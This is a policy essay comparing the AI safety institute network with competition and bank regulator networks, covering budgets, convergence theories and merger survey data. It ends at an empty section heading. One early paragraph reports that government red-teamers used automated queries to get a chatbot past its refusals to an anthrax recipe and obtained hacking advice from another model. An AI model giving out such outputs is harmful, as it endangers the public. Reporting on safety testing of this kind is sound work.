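# Coordinating AI safety institutes across unequal states: the record of competition and banking regulator networks

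## The AI institute network and the two regulator networks it is compared with

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to license or ban them. Since November 2024, ten governments, counting the European Union as one, have run a network for these institutes. The network has no treaty, and no member can oblige another to test a model, publish a result or adopt a method. The members' resources also differ widely. The British institute has more than a hundred technical staff and priority access to national supercomputers. Kenya joined through its technology envoy, and its national AI strategy mentions an institute only as a future possibility. Can agencies with such unequal means come to oversee AI in the same way when none can compel the others?

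Other regulators have faced the same question. Competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, have worked together through the International Competition Network (ICN) since 2001, and bank supervisors have worked together through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision since the 1970s. Both are informal regulator networks, meaning standing groups of national agencies that cooperate directly, without a treaty or the power to bind one another. Both also reach countries whose agencies are far smaller than the founders', and both have operated long enough to leave a record.

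### What an institute does and lacks

*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) defines AI safety institutes as bodies that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. They need to develop that science because there is no settled way to test the models. Two competent teams can test the same model and reach different answers, since the result depends so much on how hard each team tries to draw out what the model can do.

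The British AI Security Institute, for example, tests AI models by trying to get past their safeguards. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four members of its "red team" (staff who play the attacker) ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refuses, so the team uses a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it gives a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. After a test, the team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

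A competition authority can usually fine a cartel, and a bank supervisor can close a bank. An AI institute that finds a dangerous model can tell the developer and its own ministers, but what happens next depends on the developer. (The European Union is a partial exception, since its AI Office also helps to enforce the EU's AI Act.) The institutes also depend on developers for access, and it is not quite clear how much the British one gets. According to The New York Times, its researchers receive no information about how companies train and build their top models, whereas the AI Security Institute itself claims "privileged access to their development approaches". The two accounts may be describing different things, such as training data and advice on safeguards, but either way the companies decide what to show.

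### Origin, members and change of name

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The institutes formed the network that November at a meeting in San Francisco, with the United States as first chair, the Kenya News Agency reported. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join the network as separate members, while Kenya, which had not signed, became a founding member. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of December 2025, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

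Kenya is the network's only African member, as KBC, its national broadcaster, noted in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. It is also the only lower-middle-income member. *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, the Global Economic Governance Programme's summary of Oxford research on bank regulation in poorer countries, places Kenya in that class. The other nine members are rich states, except for the EU, which is made up almost entirely of them.

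CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an early set of recommendations from a Washington think tank, identifies questions the founders left open, including who should lead, whether researchers should move between institutes, and whether members should share platforms or hold an annual conference. It also points to a shortage of officials who know something about AI safety, which money alone does not quickly fix. The G7, the United Nations, the OECD and the standards bodies all draw on the same small group, and the new network would too.

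Some of these matters were settled in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The new name reflects a narrower purpose, the science of testing rather than AI safety at large. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, in 2026 according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The role includes turning the members' discussions into written best practice. The members published a first list of agreed points in February 2026 and their first guidance document that July.

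Institutes have also been dropping "safety" from their own names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Through each change, it has stayed inside the Commerce Department, and testing advanced models has remained one of its tasks.

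The membership, by contrast, has not changed. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published in July after a meeting in Seoul, names the same ten members as the San Francisco list, and no eleventh has been reported since. India is the most conspicuous absence. The New York Times counted it in May among the countries that had formed institutes, and the network arranged to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February. Yet in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), from October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, says the institute has yet to be formally constituted. The mission already has 13 projects on safe and trusted AI, but at about the same time the researcher Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur complained that India had yet to produce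 a single AI safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models. China, which The New York Times also lists as having an institute, is outside the network too.

### How unequal the members are

The British institute has £66 million a year, more than a hundred technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. It also tests some models before their release. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make its Mythos model public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute.

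The American centre has much less money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts current spending at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, counts $15 million by including this year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. If the Treasury's new £120 million were spread over five years, the British institute would gain some $32 million a year at the exchange rate The New York Times used, more than the whole request for the American centre.

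The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre would have to spend about $350,000 a year on each technical expert, including salary and overheads, to attract good ones. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computers. The think tank also estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out every task that the administration's AI Action Plan has given it, and that a stripped-down version would cost $26 million. These are an advocate's numbers, but the larger is close to what Britain already spends and the smaller is close to what the administration has requested. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One held the post for a matter of days in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in.

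Singapore took a cheaper route by giving the role of AI safety institute to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. That sum is a total for research on trustworthy technology in general, not an annual budget, so it can't be compared directly with the British £66 million, but it does show the order of magnitude. A small institute can still contribute to the common work, as Singapore's did in 2026 with a paper on how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and settings, instead of the model alone.

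Kenya's spending is hard to compare because it is unclear what to count. Philip Thigo, its Special Envoy for Technology, represented the country at the launch. According to *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, the national strategy for 2025–2030 provides for local safety standards and audits, and would "potentially" create a national AI risk and safety institute. The strategy also proposes reviewing the work visa rules to bring in foreign AI specialists, which suggests a shortage at home. Kenya would be competing for them with Britain, where the institute pays up to £145,000 a year and still finds recruitment difficult. Most of Kenya's AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026), and the country has no dedicated AI law,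 only a data protection act from 2019.

So the network's members are unequal in two separate ways, in how well equipped their institutes are and in how many leading AI developers they have. Britain has the best-equipped institute but few of the leading developers. The United States has a small and unsettled institute but most of the companies whose models the members want to test. Kenya is a member with neither a well-equipped institute nor leading developers.

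### The two older networks

The International Competition Network (ICN) is the larger and looser of the two. It has more than 140 member competition authorities, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Call for expressions of interest* (2026). Any national or multinational agency that enforces competition law can join. The members work in five groups, which the ICN lists as advocacy, agency effectiveness, cartels, mergers, and unilateral conduct (the behaviour of firms that dominate their markets). The groups write recommended practices, which are agreed but non-binding statements of how an agency should work. They also produce manuals and training videos, including one on competition policy in developing countries. The ICN decides by consensus, and each agency chooses whether and how to follow what the members have agreed. It has no headquarters or permanent staff of its own. A steering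 group drawn from the members directs it, and the agencies do the work.

The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It writes minimum standards for banks, mainly on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. It issued its first capital rules, Basel I, in 1988. Basel II, in 2004, distinguished more finely between risks, and Basel III, which came after the financial crisis of 2008–9, set tougher requirements. The Committee also keeps a set of Core Principles for how a country should supervise its banks. It decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force, though members undertake to carry the standards into their national rules. Unlike the ICN, it has a permanent secretariat, based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and staffed mostly by supervisors on loan from member agencies.

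The Committee wrote its capital rules for large international banks, yet regulators almost everywhere now refer to them. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund routinely assess countries against the Core Principles, although the Global Economic Governance Programme found little evidence that compliance makes a banking system more stable. Developing countries first helped negotiate the capital standards with Basel III, and only those in the G20 did so. Kenya, which still has no seat on the Committee, had put parts of the newer standards, Basel II and III, into effect by 2015. Of the other ten poorer countries and regions that the Oxford researchers studied in depth, only Pakistan and Nigeria had done the same.

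The AI institute network is small, like the Basel Committee, and most of its members are rich. But its members have promised each other very little, and one of them coordinates the network, which is closer to how the ICN works. Unlike the Committee, the network included a poorer country, Kenya, from the start.

### Conformity and implementation

Whether such networks produce convergence, meaning national practices that grow more alike over time, depends on whether one measures conformity or implementation. Conformity is how closely a country's written rules match the shared standard. Implementation, which conformity does not guarantee, is the use of that standard in an agency's daily work.

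Under Basel I, a bank had to hold the same capital against a loan to any ordinary company. The standard version of Basel II lets the amount vary with the company's credit rating, so a loan to a safe firm requires less capital than a loan to a risky one. Loans to companies with no rating generally stay at the old level. If a central bank copies this rule word for word in a country where hardly any company has a rating, it conforms fully, but its banks hold almost the same capital as before and its supervisors have nothing new to supervise.

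In 2015, according to the Global Economic Governance Programme, 19 of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries had implemented none of the 22 components of the newer Basel standards, 21 had implemented between one and nine, and five had implemented between ten and thirteen. Adoption was therefore wide but very selective. These figures come from national survey data, however, which mainly reflect the written rules rather than how regulators apply them. Similarly, an AI institute could endorse the network's advice on drawing out a model's full abilities but lack the computing power or the access to the model needed to follow it.

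### Three matters to judge

The first matter is capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills, computing power and legal authority that an agency can actually use. A network may add to it through training or through tools that one member builds and all can run. Or it may only lead a weak agency to sign more documents, which will increase conformity but not implementation.

Even the strong institutes limit the information they share. The British one keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, which is understandable when the research covers how to get dangerous information about anthrax from a chatbot. The American centre used to publish its evaluations. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) addressed reports that the centre had been ordered to stop. By November the Associated Press reported that it had stopped, and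 that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Members benefit from belonging to the network when they learn of a danger through it rather than from the newspapers. The competition authorities have a longer record than the AI institutes of how often this happens between agencies of unequal standing.

The last is the influence of dominant jurisdictions, states whose market, firms or expertise let them shape the shared rules or ignore them with little harm to themselves. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) commits the American centre, which NIST houses, to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and adds that the first agreed points reflect much of the centre's own work. A dominant state can also bypass the network. In late September 2026 the American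 and Chinese presidents agreed in Washington to set up their own channel for AI safety and incidents, with more talks planned for November. About a week later, Shrivastava objected that India and other countries should be part of the consultation that produces the rules, an objection that nine members of the AI institute network could also have made.

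## Theories of why agencies converge without a treaty

Competition law has no global treaty. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, traces the first major attempt to the Havana Charter of 1947, which failed, as did later efforts. National agencies therefore work through informal networks, as bank and securities supervisors do. Scholars disagree about why members would follow network standards that nobody can enforce. Some think officials who meet regularly persuade and teach one another. Others think officials agree only to what politicians and firms at home will tolerate, or that agencies end up following the states with the largest markets.

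### Persuasion among officials

The most hopeful account is *A New World Order* (2004), by the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter. Inside a network, regulators have only what the political scientist Joseph Nye calls soft power, the ability to get others to want what you want. At home, the same officials can issue rules, levy fines and press for new laws, so an official persuaded at a meeting can put the idea into force without a treaty.

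Slaughter attributes much of the persuasion to officials' lack of time and expertise. An official setting up a new agency faces more advice than anyone could read. A code of good practice from fellow regulators reduces that advice to one document, and the official can defend the choice to superiors. One of Slaughter's examples is the World Bank, which wrote purchasing rules for its own use and then advised the UN's trade law commission on a model law that more than 20 countries used in drafting their own. But the Bank also wrote its purchasing rules into every loan agreement, so while some of those countries may have been learning from the model law, others may have used it with future loans in mind.

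Slaughter relies heavily on Kal Raustiala, a law professor whose 2002 study covers networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators. Raustiala found that rules mostly pass from strong agencies to weak ones. One securities regulator told him that a main result of networking by the SEC, the American securities regulator, was the spread of the "regulatory gospel" of US securities law. The SEC trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year, and if a foreign agency lacked the legal powers to copy American practice, the SEC generally asked it to obtain them. The weak agencies wanted this help, since many were building a regulatory system from scratch.

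Raustiala also compares regulator networks to telephone networks. Each new subscriber makes the telephone more useful to existing subscribers, and each agency that shares information and enforcement work makes membership more useful to the other agencies. Strong and weak agencies therefore both have a reason to join. Raustiala argues that how far they converge on one model depends on how dominant a single agency is. In competition law, the Americans had a strong rival in the EU, whose approach Eastern Europe adopted, while smaller Asian trading nations moved towards the Japanese and Korean models.

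Slaughter does not expect everyone to converge. An agency may study the common model and reject it for its own reasons, which Slaughter calls informed divergence. This is sensible, but it makes the account hard to refute, since adopting a practice and knowingly declining it both count as success for the network. Slaughter also concedes that there was no good evidence of how far countries had converged in any of the three fields, or of whether networks were the cause. Five years later, Zaring (2009) wrote in *What Makes Networks Effective* that theorists had still not explained why some networks fail and others succeed, or agreed on what success was.

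### Officials who answer at home

Verdier's article replies directly to Slaughter, and a post of the same name on the international law blog Opinio Juris (2009) summarises its argument. Verdier argues that national regulators answer to legislatures, courts and industries at home, so they can't pursue the best global policy for its own sake. When one version of a standard would favour some countries over others, regulators split along national lines. Trade ministers might settle such a dispute with a concession in another field, but bank supervisors generally have no authority to offer lower tariffs. The network's members therefore either weaken the text until everyone can sign it or accept the version powerful states prefer.

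Problems can also arise after agencies agree on a standard. Firms press their own regulator to apply it loosely, and a network without power to monitor or punish can do little about it. Verdier expects such standards to unravel over time, as happened when banks won looser application of the first Basel accord. Where neither problem arises, networks do well. Regulators in rich countries cooperate against securities fraud, and competition authorities have reduced delays and procedural differences in reviewing international mergers. *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), a defense of networks from the same symposium, objects that their list of achievements is long and includes bank capital, drug regulation and accounting standards. Verdier grants that the Basel accord initially raised bank capital, so the disagreement is partly about how many years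 to wait before judging.

Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, identifies five aims that financial regulators have pursued together. They have largely succeeded at helping each other with supervision and enforcement, and at harmonising rules that got in the way of cross-border business. They have done poorly at raising standards where there is strong resistance at home, at keeping safety rules strict for long, and at acting jointly when a bank with branches in several countries fails, where each state often seizes what assets it can. Initiatives usually succeeded when regulators, the financial industry or the great powers strongly backed them and the other two acquiesced, a list that does not include small states.

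### States with large markets

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2001) looks at the same events from the position of the dominant financial centre, the United States, often allied with Britain. In her account, American regulators change their rules for domestic reasons, and their market is so large that no foreign reaction will make them change back. Other countries, whether or not they were consulted, then decide whether to copy the new rule based on whether they would benefit. The American response depends on whether a refusal to copy would hurt the United States.

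| | Copying pays for other states | Refusing pays for other states |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal harms the dominant centre** | Market pressure does most of the work; an international body supplies information and training (bank capital) | The dominant centre applies political pressure, often through an international body that monitors (money laundering) |
| **Refusal does it little harm** | Others copy for their own reasons; international bodies have a minor role (accounting rules) | Little convergence, and only through politics if at all |

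Accounting is the least coercive case. When the carmaker Daimler-Benz first restated its accounts under American rules, a 1993 profit of DM615 million became a loss of DM1.8 billion. The SEC still required any foreign company listing in the United States to use those rules. Many European companies adopted them, or the somewhat looser international ones, because they wanted access to investors, and nobody had to pressure their governments.

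Some countries gain by not copying a strict regulator, as happened with money laundering. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated laundering as a crime. Small financial centres earned money from banking secrecy, and American strictness made secrecy more profitable. Congress threatened to shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the American payments system, but the threat came to nothing. In 1989 the rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review each other's laws and name the countries that fall short. Turkey, for several years the only member without a criminal law against laundering, changed its laws after the group sanctioned it. Yet few countries copied the American requirement to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Even organised pressure produced much wider agreement on making laundering a crime than on the expensive daily work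 of detecting it.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argues more generally in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that power over regulation comes from the size of a state's internal market, which leaves two great powers, the United States and the European Union. In a 2007 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Drezner calls agreement between the great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Whether they agree depends on how much it would cost their own industries to adjust. When they did not agree on genetically modified food, the rest of the world divided between the American rules and the European ones. Small states can delay decisions in organisations where every member has a say, but the great powers then move the matter to a smaller club or a new body. When the UN's telecommunications agency seemed a difficult place to govern the internet, they created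 a separate organisation to manage internet names and addresses.

Great powers that disagree may also sign what Drezner calls sham standards, rules so loose that they have no effect. In *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), a reply to Drezner for Cato Unbound, Raustiala found the main argument persuasive, despite having stressed in earlier work what weak agencies gain from networks. Jonathan Bach, reviewing *All Politics Is Global* (2007), points out that the theory rests on a few cases from the 20 or 30 years in which the world has had two such markets. Bach also reports that Drezner expects agreement to be harder once China and India join them.

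Simmons and Drezner define power slightly differently. Simmons counts regulatory expertise as well as market size, and in finance the Americans had both. In the AI institute network, different countries lead in each, since the best-equipped institute is not in the country with most of the leading developers.

### Five mechanisms

These accounts overlap because several mechanisms can make agencies more alike, and each scholar stresses different ones. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, sort the mechanisms by what prompts a government to act and how it responds. They predict only which policies governments adopt, because "the adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation". Predictions about how an agency uses a policy from day to day must be based on the agency's own incentives.

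In learning, officials with a problem at home look for a country that has solved it and ask whether the solution would work for them. If agencies converge by learning, the adopters should be those that have the problem and enough skilled staff to judge the evidence, and they will often look first to countries with a similar language or history. They should use what they adopt, since they chose it for its results, but also alter it, mixing foreign and local parts. Some will look closely and decide against it.

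An agency that adopts a policy for the sake of its reputation wants to avoid looking backward or incompetent. The number of earlier adopters matters more to it than their results, and each new adopter adds to the pressure on the rest. Holzinger and Knill expect agencies to simply copy the most common model, especially when people understand an innovation poorly. The agency has a reason to make the changes its audience can see, which may go no further than the published rule. Slaughter hopes that reputation will discipline network members, but admits that a bad one brings professional embarrassment and no direct penalty. Shutting out a weak agency would also make little sense, since it is the one that most needs help.

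Under market pressure, an agency adopts a rule because its firms would otherwise lose customers, investors or access to a large market. If this explains convergence, the adopters should be countries whose firms do business in that market, and they should copy its version of the rule. Countries with few such firms have little reason to follow. Firms should actually comply where customers or foreign regulators check, and comply less elsewhere. Market pressure can also weaken rules, as when governments relax costly rules on how factories operate to stop the factories from leaving. Simmons doubts that this lowers standards everywhere, because a country with a market as large as the American one has no need to relax its own rules.

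Coercion means that a state or lender penalizes countries for not adopting a rule, or makes a loan conditional on adopting it. The countries that adopt the rule are those that depend on that state or lender, and they do so when the pressure comes. Because these countries have little room to bargain, Holzinger and Knill expect their policies to match the imposed model almost completely. How long they keep the rule probably depends on how long the enforcer keeps checking.

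Technical assistance can spread one agency's methods to another. An agency that lacks trained staff asks for help, and the helper teaches the methods it knows. Mexico, for example, modelled its environmental agency on the American one, and a network of American state and federal enforcement agencies then trained its staff. If this mechanism is at work, the agencies that adopt new methods should be the ones that asked for help, and they should adopt the helper's version, so agencies with different helpers will differ. This mechanism has the best chance of changing daily work in a poor country. Slaughter cites the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argue that states often break international rules because they lack the means to comply rather than the will. But the change may not last after the trainers leave if the agency cannot pay to continue what they taught.

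Agencies may also become alike without any contact, when governments facing the same problem separately arrive at the same answer. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people opening umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm without copying one another.

### A game between a large and a small agency

Two agencies can both want a common practice and still disagree about which one. Suppose, for example, that a large and a small competition authority each choose between two ways of reviewing mergers. Practice A relies on economic modelling and suits the large agency, while practice B relies on simple market shares and suits the small one. Each cell of this table lists the large agency's gain first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

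| | Small agency uses A | Small agency uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Large agency uses A** | 4, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Large agency uses B** | 1, 0 | 2, 4 |

If both agencies use A, neither gains by switching alone, since the large agency would drop from 4 to 1 and the small one from 2 to 0. The same is true if both use B, since the large agency would drop from 2 to 1 and the small one from 4 to 0. A and B are therefore both stable, and wanting to cooperate doesn't determine which one they will share. *International regulatory interaction*, an abstract for a European political science conference, notes that scholars usually model the problem as a game in which both states care equally about matching. That model leaves out the possibility that one state needs the match far more than the other, as the small agency does here.

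If the large agency moves first, it adopts A and gets 4. The small agency follows, because following gives it 2 and refusing gives it 0. The small agency would also follow if the large one adopted B, but the large agency would then get only 2. No one makes a threat, and the small agency gains by following, but it gets only half of what it would get under B.

Going first would help the small agency just as much if it could commit to its choice. If it chose B, the large agency would get 2 for following and 1 for refusing. But the large agency is better able to wait. If it stays with A while the small agency stays with B, the large agency ends up 1 worse off than if it had given in, and the small agency 2 worse off. The large agency also tends to have the experts and the older rules, so it has usually chosen before the small agency has begun to consider the options.

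Suppose next that the small agency has no economists, and that running A would lower its payoff by 3. If it runs A, it ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by refusing. But it can also announce A, publish the guidelines and go on reviewing mergers as before. If outsiders cannot tell, and if the gain of 2 comes from being seen to match, it keeps the 2 and avoids the loss of 3. This is adoption on paper only. It differs from Drezner's sham standards, in which the rule itself is empty, because here the rule is sound but the agency does not use it. Even if half the gain depended on actually running A, announcing it would still bring 1, which is better than refusing.

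The large agency gets only 1 from a partner that pretends to adopt A, because the two still work differently. If it had foreseen this, it could have chosen B and got 2. This outcome therefore arises when the large agency chose A for domestic reasons, as Simmons assumes, when it underestimated the small agency's costs, or when it values the announcement for its own sake.

Checking alone does not solve the problem. If inspectors always caught the pretence and the small agency then lost its 2, pretending would be worth 0, the same as refusing, and running A would still be worth −1. The small agency would stop pretending and use B openly. Help that it can use only for running A, such as economists on loan, can make running A worthwhile. With perfect checking, help worth a little more than 1 is enough. Without checking, the help has to be worth more than 3, because running A must then beat a pretence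 worth 2. The large agency gains 3 from a real match, so it would pay for help only if it could also check.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The most useful cases for comparing these theories are those in which members prefer different standards, because every theory predicts success when everyone gains by converging. If Slaughter is right, discussion should sometimes change officials' minds, including those of officials from powerful states. Verdier would expect either a vague text or the standard the powerful states prefer. Drezner would expect the outcome to depend on whether the great powers agree, regardless of what other states say.

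The direction of influence also helps test these theories. Slaughter writes that if expertise drives convergence, learning should go both ways, with large agencies sometimes adopting a small agency's practice because it works better. If they never did so over a long period, that would favour Simmons and Drezner. Researchers would have to look for changes in what the large agency does, since it can invite a small country to speak at a conference without changing its own practice.

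The order in which countries adopt is also evidence of why they adopt. Adoption that follows published results suggests learning, and adoption that speeds up as the list of adopters grows suggests reputation. Market pressure should show in trade and investment ties, coercion in the dates of loans and threats, and technical assistance in the dates of training projects. Researchers can test some of these patterns statistically, though one country may well have several motives in the same year.

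The wording of national rules can also help show why a country adopted them. Local changes point to learning if they do more than leave out the difficult parts. A word-for-word copy is more ambiguous, since a government may copy to please a lender, to look modern or just to save the cost of drafting. To find out whether an agency applies the copied rules, researchers have to look at its case files, staff and budgets, preferably after the inspectors and trainers have gone. An agency that learned should still be using the rules by then, while one that adopted them for show may never have started.

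If countries outside the network change in the same way and at the same time as its members, the network probably did not cause the change, unless its documents also reached those countries. The comparison should cover the world as well as the membership. Holzinger and Knill point out that if members converge on a practice far from everyone else's, they can grow more alike while the world as a whole grows more divided.

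## What agencies report: surveys of adoption

The ICN has repeatedly asked agencies whether they follow its recommended practices on merger notification, which cover when and how companies must tell a competition authority that they plan to merge. These are the best measured of the ICN's practices, partly because many of them are concrete. For example, it is easy to check whether a law sets a deadline for filing.

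### How the ICN makes a practice

*Surveying the Surveys*, by Anderson and Culliford, describes a three-step method that the ICN developed for mergers and then reused in other fields. Members and outside advisers, such as lawyers, economists and business representatives, first answer a survey on what each agency does and why. Where the answers point to agreement, a working group drafts a recommended practice and the members adopt it. The ICN then promotes the practice with workshops, self-assessment forms and help on request.

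Fourteen agencies and more than thirty advisers drafted the merger practices, according to Maria Coppola and Cynthia Lagdameo's chapter in Lugard's *The International Competition Network at Ten* (2011). The members adopted three practices in 2003 and ten more over the next three years. Many agreed to practices that their own laws did not meet. Askin (2013), in *Merger Review*, reports that this was true of almost half of the main drafters, including the European Commission, Germany and South Korea. The members therefore agreed on the text well before any convergence of their laws.

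The need for consensus also gave weak members some protection. According to Coppola's *One network's effect* (2011), when one small agency objected to the proposed wording, the members postponed adoption and amended the text the following year. Coppola, a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, led the ICN's group on merger notification from 2006 to 2010, so this is an insider's account.

### Merger notification and local nexus

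In most countries with merger rules, companies above a certain size must notify the competition authority before they merge. The authority checks whether the merger would harm competition, and in most places the companies must wait for its approval before completing the deal. Fewer than a dozen jurisdictions reviewed mergers in 1990, about 60 in 2000, and more than 90 by 2011 (Coppola 2011, *ICN Best Practice*). Even a fairly small deal may now need approval in ten or more countries. Most deals are harmless, and about 78% of the mergers notified to the European Commission in 2019 went through its simplified procedure.

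The ICN's practice on "local nexus" is meant to keep irrelevant deals out of this system. A country should demand a filing only when the merger has a material link to its own market, meaning that either the company being bought or at least two of the merging companies do significant business there. Suppose a carmaker with large sales in Peru buys a Canadian software firm that has never sold anything in Peru. Competition in Peru stays as it was, so under the practice Peru should not ask for a filing. A country whose law counts only the buyer's sales would ask for one anyway, and its staff would have to read it. In 2011 Kenya and Zambia required companies to notify mergers of any size.

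Merger filing rules affect a small agency's capacity. In a 2008 ICN survey, members named compulsory merger filings as the main reason they could not choose their own priorities. After the Czech Republic changed its filing thresholds, using the ICN practices as a model, filings fell from 239 in 2003 to 56 in 2005. Little evidence shows that new rules changed agencies' daily work, and counts like this are part of it. Coppola notes that agencies that made such reforms have generally not published what they saved.

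### The counts of 2007, 2011 and 2016

The first attempts to measure adoption were rough. In 2003, a business group commissioned a survey of agencies and law firms that found very mixed compliance, according to *Implementation of the International Competition Network's Recommended Practices for Merger Review* (Rowley and Campbell, 2005). The International Competition Network (ICN) then did its own desk research, published as *Implementation of the ICN Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures* (2005). Of 53 jurisdictions, 35 had some local nexus rule, eight had none, and the researchers could not find out about the other ten. The share with a rule was therefore 66% of all the jurisdictions, or 81% of those whose status was known.

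People usually compare the three later counts. In 2006 and 2007 the ICN asked 57 members about two practices, on thresholds and the timing of notification. In 2011 Coppola and Lagdameo, with help from two law firms, compared members' laws with four of the practices instead of using a questionnaire. Merger rules then existed in 87 members, and information was available for 85. In February 2016 the ICN sent a self-assessment form to 100 jurisdictions, and 80 had answered by April, according to the International Competition Network's *MWG N&P Recommended Practices Member Self-Assessment* (2017).

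| Share of jurisdictions whose rules… | 2007, agencies' answers | 2011, review of the laws | 2016, agencies' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| require a local nexus | 69% | 40% | 91% |
| use objective thresholds | 66% | 56% | 70% |
| allow filing before a signed agreement | 57% | about 80% | 81% |
| provide faster review for harmless mergers | not asked | at least 31% | 79% |

The first two figures for 2011 cover the 75 jurisdictions where notification was compulsory. An objective threshold uses figures that a company can check in its accounts, such as sales or assets. A threshold based on market share is not objective in this sense, because the company must first define the market, which is often the question the authority's review has to settle.

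According to the agencies' answers, every practice in the table became more common between 2007 and 2016, though progress looks much less even in the middle column. Other practices also became more common. Among countries that make companies wait for clearance, the share that let them file at any time before closing a deal rose from 59% to 81%. The share offering talks before the formal filing rose from 70% to 86%.

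### Correcting the 91%

Of the 80 agencies that answered in 2016, 73 (91%) reported that their thresholds required a local nexus. The form used the ICN's definition of the term, which is local activity by two parties or by the business being bought. Yet 30 agencies (38%) reported that the buyer's local activity alone could trigger a filing, which does not meet that definition. So at most 50 of the 80 agencies (62%) can have met it, and at least 23 must have given both answers. Anderson and Culliford noticed the contradiction and called the 91% "somewhat overstated", though the gap is larger than that suggests.

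Answers to another question show that the true figure could be lower still. Under the practice, authorities should count only the sales of the business being sold when a conglomerate sells one of its businesses. In 2016, 57 agencies (71%) did this and 23 did not. If those 23 were all among the 30 with a buyer-only trigger, then 50 agencies passed both tests. If none were, only 27 did. The share passing both therefore lies between 34% and 62%. That range includes the 40% that Coppola and Lagdameo found in 2011, so the share may have barely changed by 2016.

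The practices make an exception for a buyer-only trigger when the threshold is very high and other objective filters limit it. But Coppola and Lagdameo thought that only Austria and Serbia arguably qualified in 2011, so the exception would hardly change the result.

### Self-scoring and changing samples

The agencies that gave both answers were probably not trying to deceive anyone. An official might reasonably count a buyer's large local sales as a local nexus and miss the narrower meaning on the form. The table supports this reading. The agencies' 2016 answers almost match the 2011 review on whether companies may file before signing an agreement, which is a plain question of law. They differ widely from the review on local nexus, where the ICN's meaning is narrower than the everyday one.

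Faster review has a similar problem. Many authorities, including the European Commission, accept a shorter form for harmless mergers and in practice clear them sooner, although the legal deadline stays the same. Anderson and Culliford point out that one could count such countries as having faster review or not, so much of the rise from 31% to 79% may come from how people counted. Self-scoring is least reliable where the question leaves room for judgement, as it would if an AI institute were asked whether it follows the network's advice on drawing out a model's full abilities.

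The comparison over time has another weakness, because the group of agencies that answered changed. The reported share allowing filing before a signed agreement rose from 57% in 2007 (about 32 of 57 agencies) to 81% in 2016 (65 of 80). This could happen without any country changing its law if ten of the 25 agencies that did not allow early filing in 2007 did not reply in 2016, and the 33 agencies answering for the first time all allowed it already. The 2016 count would then be 32 + 33 = 65.

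That is an extreme case, but the truth may be close to it. Coppola and Lagdameo found that only six jurisdictions dropped the requirement for a signed agreement in the decade to 2011. One of them, the European Union, did so in 2004, before the first survey. At most five could therefore have done so between 2007 and 2011, which would account for about six percentage points of the rise, yet the share had reached about 80% by 2011. Most of the rise must come from differences in who answered or in how they understood the question.

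Twenty of the 100 jurisdictions did not reply in 2016, and agencies without enough staff to fill in a form may also lack the staff to reform their rules. Counting all twenty as failing the local nexus definition lowers the ceiling from 62% to 50%.

### Who conforms

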